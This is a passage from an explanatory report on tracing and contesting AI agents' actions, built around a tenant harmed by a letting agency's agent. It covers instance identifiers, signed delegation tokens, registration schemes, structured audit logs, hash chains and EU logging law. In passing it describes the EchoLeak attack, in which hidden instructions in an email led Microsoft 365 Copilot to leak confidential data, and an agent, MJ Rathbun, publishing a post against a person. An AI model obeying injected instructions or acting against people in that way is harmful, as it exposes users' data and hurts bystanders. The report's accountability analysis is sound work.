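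*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about legal claims. It argues that a claim needs one link from the action to the agent and another from the agent to a definite legal person. Monitoring agents, giving them public reputations and restricting what they can do are useful, it argues, but none gives a harmed person somebody to pursue. This is right about compensation but a little too strong about redress in general, because a platform can remove a post or suspend an account without knowing who is behind it.

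### Identifiers for running instances

Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's continuous session with it. The company that hosts the system for its users would do most of the work. (They call this company the deployer, which is not quite how the EU AI Act uses the word.) It would go like this:

1. A user starts a session, and the host creates an identifier with two parts. One part is the same for every instance of the system, and the other is unique to this instance.
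2. The host attaches some information, or links to it. Chan and colleagues suggest a system card, which describes the system and how it performed in tests, a list of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created.
3. The agent sends the identifier along with each request it makes to an outside service, such as a booking site.
4. If something goes wrong, the service reports the identifier to the host, which can find the session, investigate it and notify the user.

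People often call a file of this kind an agent card when it describes an agent. In Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in 2025 to let agents work together, an agent card lists what an agent can do and how to connect to it. The card doesn't have to name the organisation that provides the agent, so a card that lets another company's software use the agent may not help someone with a complaint.

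It is also not obvious when an agent stops being the same agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that a session the user saves and reopens should keep its identifier, because its history still explains its behaviour. If the user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both, each branch gets a new identifier linked to the original. These rules matter to the tenant because, if the letting agency's agent got a new, unconnected identifier every morning, three days of work on one application would look like the work of three agents.

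An identifier is only useful if people can trust it. Chan and colleagues describe three ways to cheat. An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to the service, but the usual encryption of web traffic guards against this. An attacker could also invent an identifier and pretend that a reputable company had issued it, but it would lack the company's digital signature. Finally, an attacker could attach a genuine identifier to a different agent, and there are existing methods of tying a signed label to one particular output to address this. These defences don't ensure that the information in the identifier is accurate. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card.

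The links between instances are probably the part of the proposal that would help complainants most. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the record of the call. When victims report the calls, investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could often do this by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the identifiers might only save time. The links might make more difference to ordinary complainants, who can't order an internet provider to trace anybody.

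The proposal works less well for agents like MJ Rathbun. The operator ran it on their own machine, so no host could have created one identifier for the whole agent, and each model company could have labelled only the part it saw. Chan and colleagues leave this problem for later work, though they suggest a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

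### Login tokens and signed delegation

Software already identifies itself to an online service, normally with an API token, a string of characters that the service issues to an account and checks with each request. But a token isn't enough to establish whether an agent acted and who runs it.

Suppose the letting agency's agent logs in to the scheduling vendor with a token linked to the agency's account. The vendor's sub-agent then opens a calendar service with a different token, which belongs to the vendor. The calendar's records show that the vendor gave the tenant the last slot, but contain nothing about the letting agency, its agent or the tenant's application. Each company issued its own token for its own purposes, so an outsider can't match the two.

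Tokens can also make separate agents look identical. If the letting agency's agent starts three helpers and shares its token with them, the vendor sees one account making a lot of requests. An agent can add its name to a request, but Chan and colleagues point out that an attacker could copy the name. The account may also be held under a pseudonym.

Authenticated delegation is meant to fill these gaps. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with their account from another. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, authorises that agent to act for the user. The delegation token refers to the other two and is signed, so a service can check that nobody has altered it.

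In the tenant's case, the delegation token might contain:

- **Authorised by:** the lettings manager
- **Agent:** the identifier of the instance handling this application
- **Allowed actions:** request documents, arrange viewings, close incomplete files
- **Property:** the flat the tenant applied for
- **Expires:** Friday at 6 p.m.

When the agent hands the viewing to the scheduling vendor, it can pass on a token that covers only the viewing and refers back to the original token. If the vendor's sub-agent and the calendar service keep that reference, someone can trace the calendar entry back to the lettings manager. The reference also preserves the grounds for the agent's authority, which Solozobov found that ordinary logs leave out.

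A valid token shows that the agent was allowed to act, not that it acted correctly. The lettings manager had authorised requests for documents, but the agent requested them from the wrong address. A vague authorisation is also of little use. If the manager signs a token that allows the agent to "handle lettings" for a year, an investigator learns little more from it than from a login.

The larger problem for the tenant is that the companies show these tokens only to each other. The tenant would see only an email about their application, and in this case no email arrives. Unless the letting agency puts a reference in its messages to applicants, the tenant won't know about its system of signed delegation, however good that system is.

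### Who issues identifiers and who can look up the owner

Several governments and technical groups are working on identifiers for agents, mostly for reasons other than complaints.

**The AI AGENT Act.** Senator Mark Warner introduced this bill in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. It went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) and was still there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarised it later that month. The bill is mainly about competition. It would make large online platforms let people use agents from other companies to shop, post and manage their accounts. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

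In a discussion draft from June, Warner (2026) set the threshold for a large platform at more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Under the draft, agents would have to keep records in real time and show them to their users on request. They couldn't pass their authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. These rules would help someone whose own shopping agent buys the wrong thing.

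The draft's provisions would do less for people affected by someone else's agent. The draft lets users, large platforms and the agents themselves complain to the FTC, but its list doesn't include, for example, a passenger who lost a seat because of someone else's booking agent. Registration would identify the company that provides an agent, not the person who gave it instructions, unless that person runs their own agent and has to register as its provider. The registration rules also don't require the FTC to open the register to the public. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a person's browser and use a website as if they were that person.

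**NIST.** In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, published a concept paper for a project on how organisations could apply existing login and authorisation standards to their agents. NIST doesn't issue identifiers to agents itself. Under Warner's draft bill, it would have to choose or write standards within 180 days of the bill becoming law. These would cover checking an agent's identity and registration, limiting and withdrawing its authority, and keeping records that others can audit. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* warned that prerequisites for the scheme, including privacy and security protections, were not yet in place.

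**Signed web requests.** A company that runs a bot can sign each of the bot's requests with a secret key and publish a matching key on its own website. The site that receives a request uses the published key to check the signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on this in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests that year. Signing is voluntary, but websites can block bots that don't do it.

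A signature gives the website a domain name that an impostor can't easily fake. If the domain belongs to a large company, the website knows whom to contact. The signature doesn't identify the user or the particular session, so a hotel with a false booking from a ChatGPT agent could contact OpenAI but would need OpenAI's help to trace either one. An individual who ran their own agent could sign its requests with a key from a website registered through a privacy service, and the hotel would learn very little about who they were.

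He et al. describe a national identity system for AI agents in China, which they planned to launch to the public in the third quarter of 2026. Some of them work for the organisations that built it, so their description is detailed but not independent. A person first proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a government body, a reference number for that person but not their name. The center then issues each of the person's agents a credential showing that a verified person is behind it. China's internet registry also gives each agent an address, similar to an email address.

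A company that deals with the agent can check that it has a verified owner but can't find out who the owner is. To identify the owner, a legal authority has to make the State Information Center hand over the reference number and then make the ministry match it to a name. He et al. call this "split-knowledge binding" because neither body can identify the owner alone. Registration is voluntary, but services can refuse agents that lack a credential.

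Sub-agents that use the same connection software as their parent share its key, so their signatures look the same as the parent's. An investigator could find the owner but not which agent acted. That would be enough to send a complaint, but it wouldn't help in working out what went wrong.

**Decentralised identifiers** are identifiers that people create for themselves from a cryptographic key, without a central registrar. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they suit agents because software can copy, change and delete agents very quickly, across companies that don't trust each other and share no registrar. Its proposal, a formal model rather than a working service, combines the identifier with a fingerprint of the agent's code, a fingerprint of its behaviour and a signed delegation from a human.

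The delegation matters for a complaint because a self-made identifier proves only that whoever uses it today has the same key as whoever used it yesterday. Shambaugh's test for the owner of MJ Rathbun had the same limit, since posting the key would have shown that someone controlled the agent's accounts without revealing their name. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can create valid identifiers at negligible cost.

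| Scheme | Who issues the identifier | Who can look up the owner | Is it compulsory? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | The FTC registers the provider | The FTC | Yes, for agents using the new access to large platforms | A bill, in committee in July 2026 |
| NIST | Nobody yet | Depends on who adopts the standards | No | A project proposal from February 2026 |
| Signed web requests | The company running the bot | Any website can find the domain, but not always the person | No | In use at some large companies, with the standard still in draft in 2025 |
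| China's identity layer | The State Information Center, with the ministry and the internet registry | A legal authority that compels two government bodies | No, but services can demand it | Built, with launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Decentralised identifiers | The agent's owner | Depends on the delegation | No | A research proposal for agents |

None of these schemes gives an affected person a direct way to find an agent's owner. They were built for platforms, websites, regulators and the police. Signed requests come closest, since a website's operator could choose to pass on the domain name. They are also the furthest along.

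### The case against identifiers

The most serious worry is surveillance. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could record an agent's identifier wherever it goes, much as they use cookies to follow people between websites. An agent that shops, books travel and answers messages for one person would leave a very complete record of that person's life. Hackers could steal the database that links identifiers to users, or a government could demand it. Companies might also rank users by how risky their agents look and unfairly shut some users out.

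The usual reply is that an owner can be traceable without being public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to number plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. It suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. Shambaugh's behaviour supports restricting access in this way. He found some clues about who and where the operator was, but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. A public register would have revealed the operator's name to everyone who was angry at the time.

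Somebody has to hold the owner's name, and people reasonably disagree about whom to trust with it. China's system hides owners rather well from companies but much less well from the state, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The two bodies that split the information belong to the same government, and only rules and procedures, not mathematics, stop it from combining what they hold. The State Information Center can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed person. An alternative is to encrypt the name so that several independent parties have to cooperate to reveal it. This is harder to abuse but harder to run, and a government might well appoint all the parties. He and colleagues conclude that nobody should build a system like theirs where courts can't restrain the authorities, but they deliberately leave open whether that rules out their own.

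The privacy debate tends to overlook how much gated disclosure can cost the person requesting the information. English courts can already order a third party that got mixed up in wrongdoing, such as a web host, to identify the wrongdoer. Applying for an order could easily cost more than the £1,500 the tenant lost. If people can identify an agent's owner only by going through a court or through two government bodies, most of those with small claims will give up.

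A simpler option would be for the intermediary to forward complaints without revealing who owns the agent. The affected person would send the intermediary the agent's identifier and an account of what happened. If the owner didn't reply within, say, a month, the intermediary could release the owner's name to an ombudsman or small claims court. This would get most complainants an answer while keeping most owners' names private. Like any complaints system, it would need some protection against people who send hundreds of false complaints.

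Businesses have a much weaker claim to privacy here than individuals. Companies' registration details are already largely public, and a letting agency that lets software contact applicants has no good reason to hide its name. The simplest rule would be to require businesses' agents to identify the business openly, and to keep gated disclosure for people who run agents privately.

Theft and impersonation are also risks. If an attacker's agent uses someone else's identifier to send spam, the innocent owner gets the blame and may not have the technical knowledge to defend themselves. Chan and colleagues say that investigators shouldn't treat an identifier as conclusive, and that everyone who relies on one should be able to see if it has been compromised. Quick cancellation also helps, though the owner first has to notice that they have lost control of the agent. In China's system, services that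 demand a credential check it on each call, so a cancellation takes effect at the next one.

Evasion is harder to prevent. People who intend harm can run an agent without an identifier, rent one from a less careful company or pay somebody else to register it. Shambaugh wants rules on identification and ownership, and obligations on platforms to enforce them, partly because anyone can run open-source models on a personal computer. Chan and colleagues would focus on services that let agents do things with large effects, such as moving a lot of money or contacting people. For example, a telephone company could require an identifier before connecting an agent's calls. But they recommend only limited experiments for now, and think services should still admit agents without identifiers, perhaps with a cap on what they can do. Under that approach, MJ Rathbun could probably still have published its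 post.

So identifiers would help more with mistakes by ordinary businesses than with malice. This is a limitation, but most affected people are likely to be complaining about mistakes. A letting agency wants its tenants to be able to find it, and they usually lack only a reference number.

Identifier requirements could burden small developers the most. If services require identifiers and only large companies can easily issue them, people who run their own agents will have to buy from those companies or go without the services. A free automated service would remove much of the cost of getting an identifier. Warner's draft would let the FTC allow providers to register by vouching for themselves, which is cheap, but the FTC or a certification body could take up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. A hobbyist who wanted an agent to manage only their own accounts would face the same process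 as a company with a million customers. An exemption for people who use an agent only for themselves would be fairer, but it could also cover hobbyists like MJ Rathbun's operator.

### Which identifiers the tenant would need

The tenant's position is much better than Shambaugh's, because they know whom they applied to. They don't need a national register to find the letting agency. They need the agency to tell them that an AI agent handled the application, and to give them a reference that leads to the right instance. Both would fit in two lines at the bottom of an email:

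*An AI agent handled this application for us. To question anything it did, reply to this address and quote reference 4471.*

The notice has to reach the person affected. A reference number printed on the request for documents would have gone to the tenant's old address. The letting agency could reduce this risk by putting the reference in its first message, when the tenant applies, and repeating it in every later message. The tenant would then have it even if a later message didn't arrive.

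To contest the debt record, the tenant needs the name of the data supplier. The identifier of the supplier's agent would help the supplier find the mistake, but the tenant can start without it. Data protection law already gives people the right to ask an organisation where it got their data, and the letting agency should be able to name the supplier if it recorded the source.

Technical links between agents would make the most difference for the viewing slot. The tenant wants to know whether the scheduling vendor's sub-agent put them last because of the "payment risk" note. With only login tokens, the vendor might see only that the viewing request came from the letting agency's account. If the request included a delegation token and the identifier of the agent that made it, the vendor could connect its choice of slot to this application. Whether anyone could then see the reason for the choice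 depends on what the companies stored with the identifier.

An identifier would also have been useful to the tenant before anything went wrong. They sent a £300 deposit, presumably after being asked for it in a message, and a scammer's agent could have sent a very similar one. A signature that the tenant's email program could check against the letting agency's website would have helped them tell the difference, and most people would value that more than a reference number for complaints.

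The tenant doesn't need to know the name of the language model yet. It might matter if the tenant or the letting agency later blames the developer for a defect, and the agency would know the name anyway.

An identifier would not help the stranger whose debt ended up in the tenant's file, because no agent ever sent them a message that could have included one. They will find out only if the data supplier notices the mistake and writes to them, or if the tenant complains first.

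## What a record of an agent's actions must contain

A tenant can use a reference number to find the right agent at the right letting agency, but this only helps if the agency kept a useful record of what the agent did. The agency has to decide what to keep before anyone complains, because the agent's working context is usually gone once the task ends.

A good record needs about a dozen facts for each step, and storing them costs very little. Making three companies' records fit together is harder, and so is keeping the record from becoming a file on everyone the agent came across.

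### Technical logs, action logs and audit trails

An operator who promises to "log everything" could mean several things. At step 31 of the lost tenancy, the agent sent a request for documents to an old address. Depending on what the letting agency kept, someone looking into it might find:

| Type of record | What it holds for step 31 | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical log | The mailing service accepted the job in 140 milliseconds, with no errors | Engineers who keep the software running |
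| Action log | The agent told the mailing service to post a request for documents to 12 Mill Lane | Someone working out what the agent did |
| Audit trail | The same action, with the manager's permission, the rule on requesting documents, the file that supplied the address and the proof of posting | An outsider checking whether the agent should have done it |

An audit trail links the action log to records of who authorised each action, under which rules and with what result. The operator keeps the trail so that an outsider can check it.

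The technical log would do little to help the tenant, because no tool failed at any of the five steps that mattered. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) say in *Agent Flight Recorder* that the usual monitoring tools for agents help a cooperative operator find bugs. Those tools are designed for logs that are written and read by the same party and that can be changed, neither of which suits a dispute.

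A record with labelled fields is also easier to search than a long stream of text. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated incidents and searched the records for the safety checks that had run and for who had delegated what to whom. Searches on labelled fields returned only relevant entries. In plain text searches, about one result in 77 was relevant for the safety checks and one in 13 for the delegations.

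### The fields, with step 14 as an example

At step 14 the letting agency's agent wrote "payment risk" to shared memory. A full entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for step 14 | Why a later challenge needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Task number | 4471 | Connects the step to the rest of the application |
| Time | 11 March 2026, 14:07:32 UTC | Shows what the agency knew by then |
| Agent instance | Lettings agent, instance 7f3 | Separates this agent from others on the same account |
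| Parent agent | None, started by the lettings manager | Shows whether another agent asked for the step |
| Authority relied on | Delegation token 52: request documents, arrange viewings, close incomplete files | Shows whether the agent had permission |
| Tool called | Write to shared memory | Shows what kind of effect the step could have |
| Input | Applicant 2209, "payment risk" | Gives the exact content to dispute |
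| Result | Saved as memory item M-118 | Lets someone find the later steps that used the note |
| Data source | Debt record D-881, attached at step 6 | Leads back to the mistake |
| Policy and model version | Applicant policy 12, agent instructions 31, exact model version | Shows which rules and software applied that day |
| Human approval | None requested | Shows whether a person was involved |
| Persons affected | Applicant 2209 | Shows whom to notify if the note is wrong |

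The authority field shows that nothing in the token covers judging whether applicants will pay, so the tenant could argue that the agent had no permission to write the note. An action log without this field would show the note, and readers would assume that somebody had approved that kind of assessment.

If the data source is missing, "payment risk" looks like the agent's own opinion. The agency might apologise and delete the note but leave the stranger's debt in the file, where the next agent could read it and write the same thing again. Later steps also need a list of sources, because without one nobody can tell whether an agent had access to the note. If the entry for step 23 lists memory item M-118, the scheduling sub-agent at least had access to the note when it gave the tenant the last viewing slot.

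The input has to include the details that determine what an action does. At step 31, the entry "requested documents from applicant" is true but omits the address, which was the problem. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found this gap in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose minimum fields for an audit record include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. The time also matters. If the tenant gave the agency a new address on the second day, the time of step 31 shows whether the agent ignored it or acted before it arrived.

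If the record omits the policy version, the agency can't show which rule the agent applied when it closed the file at step 40. The agency may have changed the rule since, perhaps because of complaints like this one. Rerunning the application on today's model would only show what the agent does now, which may differ from what it did then.

A log can record that a person clicked to confirm an action without showing that they gave the required approval. Zhao uses the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires a person to first approve a permission that names the recipient and includes the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. For one email, the agent's log, the permission server's log and the mail system's delivery record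 all match. For another, the agent's log shows only that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, and the server has no matching permission. That click doesn't meet the policy, and one such email is enough to disprove the firm's claim.

The agent's log contains no permission or shared reference number for a third email, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao concludes that nobody can decide whether the email complied. An empty approval field creates the same uncertainty, because it could mean that nobody approved the step or that the software didn't record the approval. The entry for step 14 therefore reads "none requested".

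The "persons affected" field is the hardest to fill in, because the agent can list only the people it knows about. At step 6 it should have listed the stranger whose debt it attached to the wrong file, but it mistook the stranger for the tenant. The field would still help once someone found the mistake, because the agency could search for every entry that used debt record D-881 and see whose applications the record had affected.

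### Joining the records of several companies

The simplest way to connect the records is for the letting agency to send task number 4471 with each request to another company. The data supplier stores the number with its record of the debt search, and the scheduling vendor stores it with its record of the viewing. If the tenant complains, each company finds its entries for 4471 and somebody sorts all the entries by time.

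This can go wrong in ordinary ways. The vendor's sub-agent may leave out the number when it contacts the calendar service, or the vendor may replace 4471 with its own number and later delete the table that matched the two. Clocks can also disagree. If the vendor's clock is two minutes slow and the vendor allocated the viewing one minute after the agency's agent wrote "payment risk", the combined record will show the viewing first, as if the tenant had got the last slot before anyone called them a risk.

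A shared number also can't be used to trace a mistake made before the task. The data supplier may have mixed up the two people's records months earlier, while updating its database. Its entry for 4471 would show a successful search that returned a debt. To find the error, the supplier would need a separate history of the debt record, including where it came from and how the supplier matched it to a name.

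Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a stronger link. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's entry stores the first agent's identity, the scope of its authority and the fingerprint of the entry that led to the request. The vendor's entry for the viewing would then point to one step in the agency's log. The link would show which step came first even if the clocks differ, but it depends on the vendor storing the fingerprint.

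The agency can make its own agents do this, but not the vendor's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of system: those governed by one organisation, those run by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The letting agency and its suppliers probably belong to the second group, so the agency can deal with most of these problems in its contracts. These would require suppliers to pass on the task number, keep any table that translates it, and store their records for as long as the agency does. If an agent finds a new supplier on the open internet for each task, nobody has a chance to agree such terms.

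### What a hash chain can and cannot prove

An operator that keeps its own log could change it after a complaint. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. Each entry includes the fingerprint, or hash, of the previous entry, and the software computes the new entry's fingerprint from everything in it, including the previous fingerprint.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, builds its log this way and numbers each row, so that a checking program can recompute the chain and report the first break. Here is a chain cut down to three of the letting agency's steps, with short invented fingerprints:

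| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 14 | Wrote "payment risk" | None | a71c |
| Step 31 | Sent request to 12 Mill Lane | a71c | 5e09 |
| Step 40 | Closed the file | 5e09 | c2d8 |

Suppose the agency later changes "payment risk" to "no concerns". The fingerprint of step 14 becomes, say, 93b4, but the entry for step 31 still contains the old fingerprint, a71c, so the two no longer match. The agency could put 93b4 into step 31, but that would change the fingerprint of step 31, so it would have to change step 40 too, and the final fingerprint would no longer be c2d8.

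This catches the agency only if someone else has a copy of c2d8. Otherwise the agency can recompute the whole chain, and the new version will pass every check. It could also delete step 40, since the first two entries would still fit together. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that when an operator runs its own append-only log (one designed so that nobody can change old entries), outsiders still have to trust the operator.

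The remedy is to deposit the latest fingerprint somewhere outside the operator's control. Bindschaedler and colleagues put theirs on a public blockchain, which suits companies that haven't agreed on a third party to trust. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different people different versions, with no false alarms. They accept that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when companies do agree on a third party. For a letting agency, a daily email to an outside auditor would probably be enough.

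But the system doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude this from its goals. If the agent posts a letter without recording it, the chain has no gap, because the missing entry was never part of it. A chain also doesn't make an entry true. The mistaken entry about the stranger's debt at step 6 would get a valid fingerprint, and the chain would prove only that nobody had altered the entry.

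To test whether the agent's log is complete, Zhao recommends comparing it with a record that the agent doesn't write. For example, the mailing service keeps its own list of letters. Each letter on that list should have an entry in the agent's log, and each letter in the log should be on the list. Operators should first check actions that reach people outside the company, such as letters and payments, because other companies usually have records of those. A note in the agency's own memory may have no second record.

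### What an incident investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It covers three kinds of cause: problems in how a company built or configured the agent, problems in the agent's task, tools or information, and errors in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. An accurate action log can be consistent with all three, so the log alone may not show which kind was responsible.

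Step 31, for example, could have happened for several reasons. The agent may have been following a standing instruction from the agency to use the first address on file. The database may have returned only the old address. Or the agent may have seen both addresses and picked the wrong one. Any of these would result in a letter to 12 Mill Lane, but each needs a different fix. An investigator could tell which one happened by reading the instructions and the exact text that the database returned.

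Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for more than a list of actions:

- **Activity logs** would contain all the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, including instructions, retrieved information, written reasoning and results.
- **System documentation and access** would cover the exact version and settings, a history of changes and, for serious incidents, enough access to run the agent again.
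- **Tool information** would cover what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, any errors, and the tool's state before and after, such as what was in a shopping basket.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a real request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

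Researchers disagree about whether to record the model's written reasoning, which is a separate question from whether to believe it. Ezell and colleagues consider it useful for investigating all three sorts of causes. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the model company's contract may forbid customers to log it. An operator could reasonably store the reasoning separately, for a shorter time and where its contract allows, and make sure the rest of the record makes sense without it.

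The framework is designed to help investigators prevent future incidents, and it has gaps for someone contesting a past one. The logs it recommends include user and session identifiers but don't identify the people an action affected. Investigators also depend on companies to keep the material. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If a letting agency relied on its model company's copy, that copy could be deleted before the tenant had worked out what to ask for. There is also no common format to rely on, at least for attacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds no reporting standard for security incidents involving agents.

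### Legal duties and the logging standards

The EU AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. Article 12 covers the ability to log, and two other articles cover keeping the logs.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, usually the developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None stated |
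| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26(6) | The deployer, here the operator | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

Six months is the minimum, and the compliance guide *record keeping* explains that deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's intended use. The duty covers only logs "under its control", and an operator that rents its agent from a software company may not hold them.

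These duties haven't started. The postponement of the high-risk rules became law in July and took effect on the 27th, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, dates that the law firm Garrigues also gives. As with Article 86, an agency in Dublin would have these duties only if its agent's note counted as a credit assessment.

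Article 12 mostly describes the purposes of logs, which are to spot risks and major changes, monitor products after sale, and help deployers watch them in use. It doesn't mention appeals. It sets minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those systems must be able to log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. At step 6 the data supplier's agent also matched a person to a database, so a log with almost the same fields would help the tenant.

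Two standards are meant to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, for a vote that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, would connect it to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment, so neither was finished. A standards catalogue lists mid-2027 as the publication date for the European versions of both, which would leave companies about six months before the first duties begin.

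The drafts are stronger on technical logs than on audit trails. According to a summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, the information ISO/IEC 24970 calls for in logs includes error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, escalations, times and component identifiers. An agent that sends a letter to the wrong house without a technical error would leave few such traces. The ISO/IEC draft mentions "user redress" as a possible aim of logging, but it defines an AI user as someone who uses AI products or services, which describes the letting agency better than the tenant.

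CEN's European draft *prEN 18229-1* (2026) defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough for an authority or the provider to check that the system worked as intended. A company could meet that definition and still be unable to tell an applicant why their file was closed. The draft's rule on retention is better. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs must last until people can identify the harm and trace its source. Operators outside the high-risk list could sensibly copy this rule. Someone in England usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, so logs kept for only six months could be gone long before a dispute ends.

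### Storage, bystanders and staff

The audit structure takes up little space. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system adds 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second per event. For an agency that handles 10,000 applications a year at 40 steps each, that is about 200 megabytes a year. Depositing the fingerprints on the blockchain would cost about $9 a year at the price they measured. The documents and messages that the agent reads take more room, and recording everything can produce an unmanageable amount of data. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites mobile apps that generated gigabytes of audit data in minutes. Even so, it is hard to believe that a letting agency can't afford to keep an address and a rule number.

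Privacy is a better reason to limit the log. A complete log of the tenant's application would contain information about people who never asked the agent to do anything, including a stranger's debt, the names of referees and perhaps details of whoever now lives at 12 Mill Lane. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends both traceability and strict retention periods for agents, and lists excessive data retention as a threat.

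An operator could store a pointer to the debt record instead of a copy. This keeps the debt data out of the log, but if the data supplier corrects its database, the pointer will lead to the corrected version and the evidence of the mistake will be lost. A better compromise is to keep an encrypted copy for a fixed period and extend that period when someone complains. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three.

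Deleting personal data doesn't have to break a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the content, and the encrypted content is stored alongside it. After the retention period, the system erases the content and adds an entry recording the erasure, and the chain can still be verified. The remaining fingerprint may not be anonymous, though. Unless the operator mixed in a secret before computing it, anyone could guess a short phrase such as "payment risk" and check whether its fingerprint matches.

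Accountability records also affect the people who work with the system. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. For example, some colleagues had become more careful with customers' details. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded the record-keeping, and 47% said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. One respondent described an "Orwellian feeling". Another had seen people change large amounts of information to meet their targets, then change it back after the audit.

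The respondents came from an online survey platform, most had five years' experience or less, and they were describing algorithmic systems in general rather than agents. The percentages are therefore a rough guide at best, but the behaviour is easy to imagine in a letting agency. Suppose the human approval field records how long a reviewer had the file open, and managers start using it to find slow workers. Reviewers will approve files faster. If managers look for careless workers instead, some reviewers will open the file, wait without reading it and then click "confirm". Either way, the tenant gets an approval that looks genuine in the record but involved very little review. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations could restrict the use of such records for monitoring staff, and an operator that wants approvals to reflect real review would itself benefit from doing so.

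The survey also covered whose information the records contained. Users appeared in 41% of responses, employees of other organisations in 29%, and other people affected by the system's outcomes in only 9%. The last figure is reassuring for privacy but bad for someone like the tenant, because an organisation that doesn't record whom its system affected will struggle to find them when it discovers a mistake.

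## Obtaining the record and judging whether to believe it

Even if the letting agency kept a good record of all 40 steps, the tenant still has to get hold of it, and whoever reviews the case has to decide how much of it to believe.

Getting the record is easier than it sounds, because people can ask for the data an organisation holds about them without first proving that anyone took a decision. Judging whether to believe the record is harder. The agent's written reasoning can reveal why it acted, but a factor's absence from that reasoning is poor evidence that the factor didn't affect what the agent did.

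### What an access request covers

Article 15 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept in its own version, gives people a right of access to their personal data. They normally pay nothing, don't have to give a reason and can use the answer to prepare a claim. The organisation has a month to reply, or up to three for a complex request. It must supply:

- a copy of the personal data it holds about the person
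- its purposes, and how long it expects to keep the data
- who has received the data
- where the data came from, if not from the person
- for automated decisions under Article 22, meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences

Only the last item requires a decision, so the second tenant, who lost a flat purely because a letter went astray, can still ask which address the agent used and when. The words "payment risk" are covered too, because an opinion about a person is personal data.

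But the right covers only data about the tenant, not whole documents or every part of a log entry. The agency could hand over "Applicant 2209, payment risk" and withhold the agent's instructions, the model version and the rule that closed the file, which a reviewer may need most.

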